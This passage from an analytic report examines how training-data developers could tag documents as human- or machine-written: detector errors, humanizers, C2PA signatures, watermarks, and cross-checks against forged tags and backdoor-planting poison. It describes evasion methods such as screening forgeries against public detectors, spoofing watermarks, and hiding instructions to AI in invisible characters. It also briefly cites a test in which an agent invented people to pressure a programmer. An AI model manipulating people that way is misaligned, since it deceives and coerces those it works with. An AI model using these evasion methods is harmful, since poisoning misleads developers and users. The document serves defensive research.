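Nobody knows what share of the machine text on the web has gone through a humanizer, and the "one-third" is only an assumption. Most of these detectors would keep ε below 3% if there were no humanizers. With humanizers, ε for the same product can be about 1% or 13%, depending on which test we trust. Even 15% is only half the machine share of the untagged corpus, and the translation experiments by Riley and colleagues suggest that a tag can steer a model despite errors on this scale. But 15% is far too high for the requests for superhuman work discussed earlier, where a false-human share of 0.1% could be too much.

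Smaller studies also found that detectors do poorly on rewritten text. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested three detectors on 49 samples by the Chinese model DeepSeek. The detectors caught 71%, 58% and 52% of the samples after humanizing. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested five detectors, mostly older research ones, and only one separated human text from rewrites by current models with an AUROC above 0.8. A humanizer can also change a number or drop a name while leaving the overall meaning nearly the same, according to the same paper. A humanized page tagged as human may therefore teach the model errors that the original machine text did not contain.

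### Judging an essay and tagging a corpus

A teacher who uses a detector worries most about accusing an honest student, so detector companies try to keep false positives low. A developer who wants only human writing in the data tagged "human" worries more about AI text that the detector misses. Jabarian and Imas suggest setting a maximum rate for whichever error matters more, then adjusting the threshold to meet it. In their data, lowering Pangram's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 cut the average miss rate from 1.9% to 0.9% and raised the false positive rate from zero to 0.1%. GPTZero's error rates hardly changed with the threshold.

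A lower threshold would not have detected the humanized abstracts. Pangram gave humanized versions of the recent abstracts an average score of 0.03 to 0.04, so most of them probably scored well below even a threshold of 0.1.

A small test can't rule out a false-positive rate that would matter across a training corpus. Karr and colleagues found no false positives among 306 abstracts from 2013–2015, but a detector with a true rate of almost 1% could produce that result by luck about one time in twenty. Across 700 million human documents, a 1% rate would mean 7 million wrongly tagged "machine". Jabarian and Imas paid an average of 2.3 cents per passage for Pangram and 5.7 cents for GPTZero. At those prices, tagging a billion documents would cost $23 million with Pangram or $57 million with GPTZero, though a developer would more likely negotiate a discount or build a cheaper detector.

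A crawl also contains far more kinds of writing than a classroom does. Pangram flagged 2.1% of chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023–2025. Some of those scholars may have used AI, so some of the flags may be correct. But Karr and colleagues found that high scores were associated with long words and academic vocabulary, even after they adjusted for field. A detector may therefore make more errors in some subjects than in others.

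There is less evidence for other languages. Adam and colleagues tested detectors on 1,100 human texts from 24 languages, or about 46 per language if evenly divided. GPTZero caught 97.6% of the machine texts with almost no false positives, but their figures imply that Originality flagged about 15% of the human texts. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) notes that there has been little research on detectors for Arabic.

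A detector trained on recent models may also generalise poorly to weaker ones such as GPT-2, as Adam and colleagues concede. A teacher in 2026 will rarely see an essay by GPT-2, but a web crawl contains years of output from older models, article spinners and translation programs.

Many web pages mix human and machine writing. Of 4,631 human texts that a language model had polished, GPTZero identified 90% as polished, which it counts as a kind of AI text. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts after a model had rewritten them to improve the prose. Developers have to decide whether such text belongs under "human" before they can judge whether a detector was right. If the tag is meant to make the model write like people, "unknown" may be the safest choice.

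Detectors can at least check rules that tag whole sites. According to a quotation on GPTZero's website, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran GPTZero and another detector, Binoculars, on 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 and found that as many as 5% contained significant AI-generated content. A rule that tags everything on Wikipedia as human-written would have mislabeled those articles. The detectors' errors affect the estimate, but they matter less when estimating a rough share of a large group than when judging a single page.

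A forger can test pages on a public detector before posting them. If the forger posts only the pages that pass, the same detector will miss all of them when the developer runs it on the crawl. A published detection rate of 95% doesn't apply to these pages, because it describes pages that nobody has screened this way. A private detector makes this screening harder, but a page that fools one detector may well fool another trained on similar data.

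The developer has one advantage over the teacher, who usually has to judge an essay within weeks. A stored crawl doesn't change, so the developer can keep checking old pages for years with detectors that didn't exist when the forger chose the wording. These can include detectors trained on the output of humanizers that were new when the forger used them. However, the new tags can improve only models trained after the pages are retagged.

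## What would a cryptographic signature prove about authorship?

A valid signature would prove that somebody with a particular secret key approved an exact sequence of bytes. It would not prove that a person composed them, because anyone can paste a chatbot's article into a document and sign it. A signature can still be better evidence than a detector's score. A forger can keep changing a text until a detector labels it human-written, but needs a newspaper's key or cooperation to get its signature. Nobody seems to have used signatures to tag a training corpus, so their effect on authorship tags can only be inferred.

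### How signing works

The signer's software generates a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. To sign an article, the software computes the article's hash and combines it with the private key to make the signature. Anyone who has the article, the signature and the public key can check whether the three match.

Small numbers are enough to show how RSA, a widely used method, does this. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the article's hash is 4. The signer raises the hash to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

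signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

A reader uses only the public numbers to reverse the step:

16³ mod 33 = 4

The result equals the hash, so the signature is valid. If somebody edits the article and its hash becomes 5, the reader's calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. Signing the new version requires the private key. Anyone could work out this example's private key, 7, by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a practical time.

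The check applies only to the bytes, so a false statement in the original article has no effect on it.

### One article with a content credential

A bare signature doesn't show who owns the key or what the owner meant by signing. A content credential adds this information in a signed record of where the content came from and how it was edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project, publishes an open standard for these credentials.

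Suppose Jane Miller, this time a real reporter, writes about kettles for a newspaper that signs its web pages. The newspaper's publishing system first writes a set of assertions, or statements about the article. C2PA (2025) requires two. One lists what the signer says happened to the article, such as "created", "edited" or "published". The other, called a hard binding, ties the credential to the article with a hash, so any later change to the article invalidates the credential.

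Other assertions, called ingredients, hold the edit history. Miller's earlier draft is a parent ingredient, and a chart she inserted is a component. If she asked a chatbot for an outline, her prompt can appear as an input. The software validates each ingredient when adding it and records the result.

The system then writes a claim, which connects the assertions to the signer, and signs it with the newspaper's private key. It includes a certificate from a certificate authority, which confirms that the matching public key belongs to the newspaper. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to identify sites. A separate time-stamp authority can confirm that the article and its credential existed at that moment, which dates the text as reliably as a published hash.

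To verify the credential, a crawler recomputes the article's hash, checks the signature against the public key, and follows the certificate to an authority on C2PA's trust list. It should also check that the authority has not revoked the certificate. If everything passes, the newspaper's key signed this article and the newspaper's claims about it. As C2PA points out, these checks don't establish whether those claims are true.

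### Valid signatures on machine text

If Miller pastes in a machine-written article and the newspaper records it as her work, every check still passes. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated* could likewise have taken its contractor's word and signed the reviews, with their invented bylines, in good faith.

The strength of a signature as evidence therefore depends on who can get one. Suppose honest writers in some field sign half their pages and forgers get a valid signature on one page in a thousand. A signature then divides the odds of forgery by 500, while a missing one only doubles them. If forgers can sign as easily as everyone else, for example through a free blogging service that signs whatever its users post, a signature doesn't change the odds.

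Signatures also let the developer reliably group pages by source. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that pooling many pages from one source makes machine text easier to detect. If a signer turns out to have vouched for machine text, the developer can find everything else signed with the same key and move it to "unknown".

A thief who copies the newspaper's private key can sign machine text in its name until the newspaper notices and the certificate authority revokes the certificate. Trusted time-stamps limit the damage, because articles with a time-stamp from before the theft remain credible. Without them, the thief can give a new forgery an old signing date. C2PA recommends storing the certificate's status at the time of signing, but that record can't reveal a theft the newspaper discovers a month later, so a developer would have to check for revoked certificates again before each training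 run.

Honest articles can also fail the check. A certificate eventually expires, and if nobody added a trusted time-stamp before then, the credential becomes invalid.

A dishonest or careless certificate authority is harder to deal with, because it can certify a newspaper that doesn't exist. C2PA accepts authorities onto its trust list only if they follow its certificate policy. Software makers must sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that their products meet the standard before C2PA lists those products as conforming. The certificate also records how well the signing product protects its keys. These rules make false certificates less likely, but they don't show whether a person wrote the signer's articles. They could also make signing too difficult for a blogger who writes her own publishing software, so a developer who tagged only signed pages as "human" might apply the tag mostly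 to large publishers' pages.

### Records of writing and proof of personhood

Writing-process records are meant to give more direct evidence of how a text was composed. A word processor can log every keystroke, deletion and paste with its time, and sign the log. If Miller pasted in a finished article, the log would show it. If she retyped the article from another screen, the log might look the same as for ordinary writing. At 40 words a minute, retyping 250 pages of 1,000 words each takes about 104 hours, which makes a small poisoning attack slower but not impractical. A program that imitates typing, with pauses and corrections, would avoid even that work unless the word processor could confirm that the keystrokes came from a real keyboard.

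Logging places a considerable burden on honest writers. A full log includes their working hours and the sentences they deleted, perhaps with a confidential source's name. The newspaper could keep the log private and publish a signed summary, but then the developer would again have to trust the newspaper. People who dictate, write by hand or use assistive software may have unusual logs or none.

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing their name. An issuer, such as a government, checks each applicant and gives each person only one credential, so a website can limit how many accounts one person opens. In the test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the agent that invented several people to pressure a programmer would have needed a separate credential for each. But the credential doesn't show who wrote a text. The holder can use it to post a chatbot's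 article, or rent it to a forger.

The privacy of such a credential can also work against the developer. If Miller uses one pseudonym everywhere, anyone can connect her posts on a medical forum with her posts about work, so some designs give her a different pseudonym on every site. A forger with a single credential can then put one page on each of 250 sites, and in the crawled data the pages will appear to come from 250 unrelated people. Some people also have no identity papers, and others will refuse to give an issuer their fingerprints or an iris scan. A "human" tag that required this credential would exclude their writing and almost everything already on the web.

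### Getting a credential through the crawl

C2PA designed its credentials largely for media files. C2PA (2026) announced support for plain text in February, as part of version 2.3 of the standard. The newest version appears to be 2.4, which Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports. Encypher sells signing services and says it wrote C2PA's text specification. Its software can attach a credential in three ways, but ordinary data cleaning can undo all three.

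| Text | Where the credential is | What would remove or break it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | In the page's header code, or in a separate file linked from there | Extracting only the article's text |
| Source code, Markdown and similar formats | In a marked block inside a comment or at the top of the file | Deleting comments or header blocks |
| Plain text | In invisible characters after the last word | Deleting invisible characters, or copying only part of the text |

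For web pages, Encypher prefers to keep the credential in a separate file. A crawler that saves only the page would then have the credential's address but not the credential. C2PA also lets a site keep credentials in an online store and give the address when it sends the page, which creates the same problem.

As with a published hash, the developer therefore has to verify the credential before cleaning the page. The crawler should save the original bytes and any linked credential, check them, and record the signer, the timestamp and the result in its own database before other software extracts the text. If a language model later rewrites the page, the signature does not cover the new wording.

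A web page also contains more than the article. If the signature covers the whole page, a new sidebar headline or reader comment invalidates it. The site could automatically sign the page again after every change, but it would then also be signing the comments, including any that an attacker planted.

The method for plain text encodes the credential in variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between forms of the character before them. There are 256 selectors, so each can stand for one value of a byte, and a 5,000-byte credential becomes about 5,000 invisible characters. In *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, submitted to the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) say that this use does not conform to the standard, although the characters themselves are valid.

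In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (2026), Freytag, Davis and Scherer then proposed that only a single selector directly after a suitable character should count. They recommended that software show any other selectors as missing characters, because attackers can use invisible text to hide instructions to AI systems. The committee adopted definitions based on a revised version of the proposal in April 2026, for Unicode 18.0, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026). In January, it had recommended a formal liaison between the Unicode Consortium and C2PA.

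Software that follows Freytag and colleagues' advice would display thousands of missing-character symbols after a signed article. Developers who clean training data also have good reason to delete the characters that hold the signature. Encypher says these characters survive copying and pasting, but a reader who copies only the first three paragraphs leaves them behind. If a page contains two complete signed texts, validation reports an error because it finds two credentials.

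It's unclear how many text publishers sign their work. C2PA reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live uses of content credentials, but that figure includes photos, video and all other media, with no separate count for text. Since support for plain text is new, signed articles are probably a tiny part of any existing crawl.

### Watermarks in machine text

AI companies can watermark what their models write instead of asking people to sign human writing. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the wording, so it survives text extraction and most copying, unlike a content credential.

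One well-known method divides the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new token, using a secret key and the preceding tokens. The model then favours green tokens slightly. A detector with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens in a text. If the text has T tokens, G of them green, and the green list always covers a fraction γ of the vocabulary, then

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

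measures how far the count is above what chance would produce. With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones. A count of 140 gives z = 5.7, which should happen by chance in fewer than one text in ten million, if the tokens behave independently.

Google's SynthID uses a different selection rule. The model generates several candidates for the next token, and a knockout tournament picks one using scores that depend on a secret key. The detector checks whether a text's tokens have unusually high scores.

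A watermark is good evidence for a "machine" tag, but its absence is poor evidence for a "human" one. Unmarked text may come from a model that doesn't watermark its output, including any model that a forger downloads and runs privately. Paraphrasing can weaken the pattern, and short texts contain too few tokens for reliable detection. Suppose machines wrote 30% of a corpus and half of that text has a detectable watermark. If the developer tags everything else "human", the false-human share, ε, is 17.6%. If 90% of the machine text has a detectable watermark, ε is 4.1%.

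Watermarks can also be forged. Sadasivan and colleagues worked out the red and green lists of such a scheme and used them to forge watermarked text, according to *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025). A simpler attack changes a few words in genuine watermarked text. In an example from *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), an attacker turns a model's praise into harsh criticism, which appears to be the model's own if the watermark survives.

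These attacks produce new text or edit machine-written text. They don't show that an attacker can watermark an existing human article, but someone who knows the green lists could presumably replace words with green synonyms until a detector flagged the article. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) found that forgeries made by learning a watermark's pattern leave traces of their own. Making the lists depend on more preceding tokens makes such forgery harder but also makes the watermark easier to destroy by editing.

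A forged watermark is usually the less harmful error in a tagged corpus, because it puts human text under the "machine" tag. It can do more harm on a narrow topic. If humans had written only 50 pages about kettles, an attacker who got them all tagged "machine" would leave only forgeries under the "human" tag. However, the attacker would have to alter pages on other people's sites to do this.

### Legal duties to mark machine text

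In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form. Weil's *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that systems are exempt if they only assist with editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, as Daws's *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* (2026) and Dent's *EU announces new rules on AI transparency* (2026) reported the next day.

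In June, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) described a proposal to extend the deadline to 2 December 2026 for providers already on the market. If the EU adopted this extension, a crawl from autumn 2026 could still include unmarked text from their older systems.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Its final version of 10 June 2026 calls for at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark, because no single technique is good enough, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* (2026). Under the code, providers should also offer tools for detecting their marks. A developer would need these tools to use the marks for tags. The European Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July, but following it does not conclusively prove compliance.

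It's less certain how this applies to plain text, which has no natural place for metadata. In January, Constable and Hadley expected Microsoft to argue that plain text should be outside the scope of enforcement.

Publishers have a narrower duty to disclose AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* notes that ordinary marketing copy typically falls outside the duty. A machine-written news story that an editor approved, or a machine-written kettle advertisement, can therefore appear without a visible label. A pipeline that treats unlabelled pages as human would wrongly tag both as human-written.

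China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on some AI-generated content and hidden ones in file metadata, and they prohibit maliciously removing or forging the labels. Online platforms must check uploaded files and distinguish between confirmed, possible and suspected AI content. A developer could keep the confirmed content separate by tagging the last two groups "unknown", but the pipeline will lose the hidden labels if it extracts the text before reading the file's metadata.

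*Classification and Tagging System for Digital Content to Preserve Clean Datasets* (Williams, 2025) also proposes labelling human work directly. Its metadata would record whether a person or an AI system produced a piece of content, so that developers could exclude machine text from training data. Williams, an independent researcher, submitted the proposal as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, with an expiry date of 24 December 2025. Anyone can submit such a draft. According to the IETF's notice on another individual submission, *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025), the IETF has not endorsed that draft, and it has no formal standing.

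A tag of the kind Williams proposes would be no better evidence of authorship than a byline unless a trusted party signed it. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Thomson, 2025) describes a different set of labels, which an IETF working group is developing. Site owners would use them to state whether automated systems may use their content, whoever or whatever wrote it.

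## Can cross-checks find forged tags in a corpus?

Cross-checks can find some forged tags, especially when a forger works in bulk or uses the name of someone who has published a lot. A cross-check compares a document's tag with independent evidence, such as who owned the site or how the named author writes elsewhere. Nobody seems to have run a full set of these checks on a corpus with forged authorship tags, so the evidence on how well they work comes from related tasks and from arithmetic.

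### Why random audits miss rare forgeries

The simplest way to look for false tags is to read a random sample. Suppose a billion documents include 250 forgeries, the number that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A sample of a million then contains at least one forgery with probability

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%

The auditor would need to read about 12 million documents for a 95% chance of finding a forgery. At a minute each, that is 200,000 hours, or roughly a hundred years of full-time work. If the auditor recognises only half of the forgeries they read, the 22% chance falls to about 12%.

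Finding nothing is not very reassuring either. If a share p of the corpus is forged, 10,000 random documents contain no forgery with probability (1 − p)^10,000. To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean sample one time in twenty, we set this to 5%:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / 10,000 ≈ 3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

So the rate is probably below 0.03%, but in a billion documents that still allows 300,000 forgeries.

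Audits are much better at measuring bulk mislabeling. If 2% of the "human" tags are false, a sample of 1,000 of them will contain about 20 errors, and the auditor's estimate will usually fall between 1% and 3%. That is precise enough to distinguish a labeler whose "human" tags are false 2% of the time from one whose tags are false 9% of the time. Because errors cluster, the auditor should sample each language and subject separately. If 60 documents sampled from one group contain no errors, the error rate in that group is probably below 5%.

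Rare forgeries need checks targeted at individual topics, because an attacker who wants to control a topic must forge more pages about it than there are genuine ones. In the kettle example, with 250 forged pages and 50 genuine ones, ten random "human" pages about kettles would include about eight forgeries. But the developer doesn't know that the attacker chose kettles, and checking ten pages on each of a million topics would mean reading ten million pages. Software therefore has to narrow the search first, perhaps by finding topics where most "human" pages come from recently created sites.

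That software needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. Suppose a check flags 90% of forged pages and 0.1% of genuine ones. In the billion documents, it flags 225 forgeries and a million genuine pages, so only about one flag in 4,400 is correct. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 200 forgeries and 1,000 genuine pages if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) warns of the same problem in a detector for the document collections that chatbots search. That detector also becomes less sensitive when the attacker plants only a few documents.

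### Later events and changed pages

Software can easily search for mentions of events later than a text's stated date, but choosing the search terms takes care. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a 3.1-billion-word corpus of Polish from before 1918, built from library catalogues with unreliable dates. Its makers searched for modern words, web addresses, ISBN patterns and later years in date phrases, then read the matches and removed more terms from the list than they added. They kept "Hitler" and "Gestapo" but removed "Stalin", which was already a surname in the press of 1914, and "Polish People's Republic", which activists were using in 1905–07, decades before the communist state of that name.

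Genuine old texts can also contain modern additions. Luo and colleagues had to strip library stamps, catalogue numbers and donor notes from scanned books. A developer who treated every modern word as a sign of forgery would reject many of these books.

Dating a text by its style can catch forgers who avoid mentioning later events, but forgers can train a model to imitate the style of the period. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from books published in 1905–1914. A program that dates text by style then gave the model's output almost the same spread of dates as real text from the period. But the program was trained only to predict dates, not to tell authentic passages from imitations.

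Comparing successive crawls can catch somebody who replaces an old page's text but keeps its address and date. Redesigns, corrections and updated sidebars cause false alarms, so the comparison should cover only the main text and ignore small edits. A forger can avoid detection by creating a new page and never changing it.

### Owners, copies and bursts

Domain registration records can show that somebody registered a site's domain again after it lapsed, but that may have been the honest owner, as in the earlier example of the 2018 blog post. A forger can also buy a domain from its owner before it lapses, which leaves the registration date unchanged. The check doesn't help detect comments that a forger plants on other people's pages.

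Near-duplicate pages under different authors' names are more informative, because at least one of the names is probably wrong unless the authors worked together or one page reprints the other. Developers already search for near-duplicates at scale. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes comparing tens of billions of documents in a single pass. The usual method, MinHash, breaks each document into overlapping runs of words and measures

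J = runs in both documents / runs in either document

Comparing every pair would take too long. The software therefore applies a hash function to all the runs in a document and keeps the smallest result. Two documents have the same smallest result with probability J. With 100 hash functions arranged in 20 groups of five, the software can call two documents a possible match if they agree on every value in at least one group. The probability of this is

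P(match) = 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

The software finds 99.96% of pairs at J = 0.8 and about 5% at J = 0.3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that then compares possible matches word by word and deletes the lower-ranked copy. The developer should record the authorship tags on all copies before deleting any, or the evidence that the tags conflict will be lost.

Syndicated news and press releases cause most of the innocent matches between articles, and menus and other repeated page elements cause others. Index's developers found one menu of month names 156,000 times in Common Crawl. A match also doesn't show whether a machine wrote the text or which name is false, although the copy with the earliest first-seen date is more likely to be the original. A forger can avoid matches by having a model write new text for every page.

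A sudden burst of publication can expose forged tags. If an author had five pages a year for a decade and then 250 in a week, someone else may be using the name. The developer has to count pages by the date they were first seen, not the date they were given. But bursts also occur when a newspaper puts its archive online or a crawler discovers an old site. A forger can avoid creating a burst by publishing slowly or spreading the pages over many names.

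### Does the page read like its author?

Authorship verification compares a disputed text with writing known to be by the named author. Many systems report a log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = log [P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors)]

A positive value supports the named author, and a negative value counts against them. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) tested whether a language model could get a positive value for a forgery. They gave GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite somebody else's text in that person's style. They tried four kinds of prompt and six verification systems. The great majority of the ratios were negative, and elaborate prompts did not consistently do better than a one-sentence request. One system, AdHominem, often gave values near zero,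 which don't support either conclusion. The systems' results were least decisive for emails and most decisive for tweets.

Some systems rejected the imitations more reliably than real texts by other people. On emails, a system called LUAR rejected imitations at a rate 69% higher than its rate for human text by the wrong author. GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied than that of people, who repeat their favourite phrases. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR may partly be detecting machine text instead of judging who wrote it.

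Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, used newer models and looked more closely at why an imitation succeeds. They gave each of six models three reviews by an Amazon customer and asked for a new one about a different kind of product, repeating this for 100 customers. A review passed if LUAR placed it within a threshold distance of the customer's own reviews. They used the threshold that best separated same-author from different-author pairs.

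| Model | Reviews that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Much of Gemini's success came from copying the examples. Depending on the prompt, its reviews contained 690 to 743 exact sentence matches with the examples, compared with 58 between the customers' own reviews. It kept copying even when the prompt forbade it. A search for reused sentences would therefore catch many of the imitations that pass verification, if the crawl contains the originals.

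The two studies agree that simple prompting rarely reproduces a person's style. Zeng and Nini conclude that verification holds up against beginners, while Gupta and Ishihara stress that plagiarism can raise a similarity score. They also found that customers with a consistent style were easier to imitate. Because they had chosen the 100 most consistent customers, the pass rates may be lower for ordinary writers.

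Neither study tested an attacker who revises a text until it passes or fine-tunes a model on one author. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which more strategic attacks with open-source models succeeded in up to 78% of impersonations. Epoch AI tested the AI-text detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality on machine text that imitated particular authors. According to The Decoder, all three missed it far more often than plain machine text, especially in scientific writing.

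Checking whether a page matches its named author's style requires reliable samples of that author's writing. If 250 of the 300 pages under a name are forged, the forgeries will fit the author's apparent style better than the genuine pages do. The developer should therefore compare new pages with copies of the author's work saved before the suspicious pages appeared. An invented author has no earlier writing, so the check can't expose one. Genuine pages can also fail the check if they were heavily edited or the author was writing in an unfamiliar genre.

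### Asking a frontier model who wrote it

The newest language models can often recognise an author without being given samples of their other writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text, with no web access or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also named the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

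A developer could cross-check a byline by comparing it with the model's answer about who wrote the text. Confident answers are the most useful. On recent public texts, Fable was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong author with at least 80% confidence.

Cross-checks work mainly for prolific writers. Fable identified the writer of 69% of comments by Reddit users with over 500 posts in the past year, but 2% of those by users with none. If a model fails to name a little-known blogger whose name is on a post, that is almost no evidence that the tag is forged.

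The model also relies on clues that a forger can copy. In public peer reviews, Fable named the reviewer 80% of the time when the review cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the time otherwise. A forger could add a few citations to the claimed author's work. Topic alone also helps. Claude Opus 5.5 named one of the authors for 53% of 34 recent papers when given only the title and abstract and asked who works on the problem.

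To test imitation, Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 users, given only the username and the forum, and then asked the same model who wrote them. Among the 166 users whom Opus had good knowledge of and could identify from real comments, it named the imitated user at least once for 74, or 45%. It never did so for the 149 users whom it had no knowledge of and could not identify. So a forger using the same model can best imitate the prolific authors for whom the check works best. This result is less reassuring than Zeng and Nini's, although recognition by one model is a looser test than six verification systems.

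The same models can also classify texts as human- or machine-written. On 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as the detector Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 English human texts, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. Desai and colleagues had limited these to texts with trustworthy human authorship, excluding non-English documents and old web pages that might contain machine translation or added AI summaries. A crawl is full of such pages, so the false-alarm rate there could be much higher. On news published after the models' release, Carbon flagged 0.5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written. One of the study's authors works for Pangram's maker.

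False dates may mislead these models a little. In 9.5% of its explanations for human texts, Opus argued that the text must be human because it contained a date from before modern language models. When Opus made that argument about texts with human ideas and machine-written prose, its accuracy on who wrote the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. But dates seldom determined the models' verdicts. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, three leading models each changed at most four verdicts on the prose.

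Desai and colleagues put the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram 4.1 at $376, at list prices and for documents averaging 751 words. Checking a billion documents would cost $27 million with Sol or $376 million with Pangram. If cheaper checks first narrowed the corpus to 100,000 suspicious documents, running Sol on them would cost about $2,700.

### Combining checks on one page

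Suppose a blog post about kettles is dated 2018 and attributed to the reporter Jane Miller, and that one in 1,000 such posts is forged. The developer finds four suspicious facts about the post and gives each a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that fact is among forged posts than genuine ones. The ratios in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Ratio on its own | Ratio given the evidence above it |
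|---|---|---|
| Somebody re-registered the domain in 2024 | 20 | 20 |
| A crawler first saw 40 posts in the same week | 10 | 1.5 |
| The style doesn't fit Miller's other articles | 5 | 5 |
| A detector flags the text | 8 | 2 |
| Product | 8,000 | 300 |
| Probability of forgery | 89% | 23% |

Multiplying the ratios in the middle column assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes. They don't. An honest owner who let the domain lapse and later restored the blog from a backup would cause both the re-registration and the burst. If 60% of honest re-registered blogs show such a burst and 90% of forged ones do, the burst adds a ratio of only 1.5. Similarly, if verification systems partly detect machine text, a feature of Miller's writing that misleads the detector may mislead the verifier too. The correct rule for two pieces of evidence, A and B, is

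ratio(A and B) = [P(A | forged) / P(A | genuine)] × [P(B | A, forged) / P(B | A, genuine)]

To estimate the second factor, the developer has to run all the checks on the same set of pages whose true authorship is known.

The same caution applies when a page passes the checks. A forger who buys an active old site also gets its unbroken registration, years of earlier crawls and normal rate of publication, so a page that passes all three checks offers little more evidence that its tag is genuine than a page that passes one.

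Both 89% and 23% are far above the 1% threshold from the earlier example of a strict "human" tag, so the developer should tag the post "unknown". The re-registration alone would have justified that tag, since it raises the probability to about 2%. The exact figure matters more if the developer is deciding whether to tag the entire blog "machine".

### Searching the whole corpus for poison

Some researchers look for poisoned documents as a group, without knowing which attack was used. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *TraceGuard* that even a small set of poisoned examples must push the model in a common direction, so they should share patterns. Their filter for image-and-text data looks for recurring text, unusual relations between pictures and captions, and changes when part of the caption is removed. Across 19 attack setups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples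 and 5.4% of the clean ones. It did worse against attackers who adapted to it, and it removed material from corpora that contained no poison.

At those rates, a search of a billion documents would flag 246 of 250 forgeries and 54 million genuine documents. A developer could tag all the flagged documents "unknown" instead of deleting them, but some subjects might then lose most of their pages tagged "human".

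Plain text can be harder to screen. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three anomaly detectors on fine-tuning data that was 2% poisoned. Most versions of the detectors found none of the poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378. The poisoned examples were fluent, harmless-looking answers on relevant subjects, and a competent forger's pages would have the same qualities.

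*TARE* (2026) argues that filtering only multiplies the attacker's work. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker submits 2,500 to get 250 through, and if it removes 99%, they submit 25,000. This assumes that each document's chance of passing stays the same however many the attacker submits. Checks for near-duplicates and bursts work better as the number of submissions rises, so 25,000 pages should be easier to find than 250. An attacker who makes every page different and spreads the submissions over years would avoid much of that extra risk.

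Searching before training is also important. *TARE* points out that if 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through the training data, the first appears after about 0.4% of it. Going back to a version of the model from before the attack would then mean starting almost from the beginning. If all the poison came from one known source that the developer used late in training, little training would have to be repeated.

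*DataDignity* (2026) is probably the closest thing to a test on forged provenance. It used three language models to write 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about people, places and events that don't exist, then continued a model's training on them. The task was to identify the article behind a given answer, which tests whether an investigator can trace a suspicious answer to its source, but not whether a cross-check can pick out the fabricated article beforehand. To test that, researchers could adapt the design of *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which pairs each poisoned document with its clean original and runs both through the same filters. Pairs of genuine and forged pages, with realistic domains, dates and bylines, would give the first measured error rates for these checks on authorship tags.

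## What can tests on the trained model reveal?

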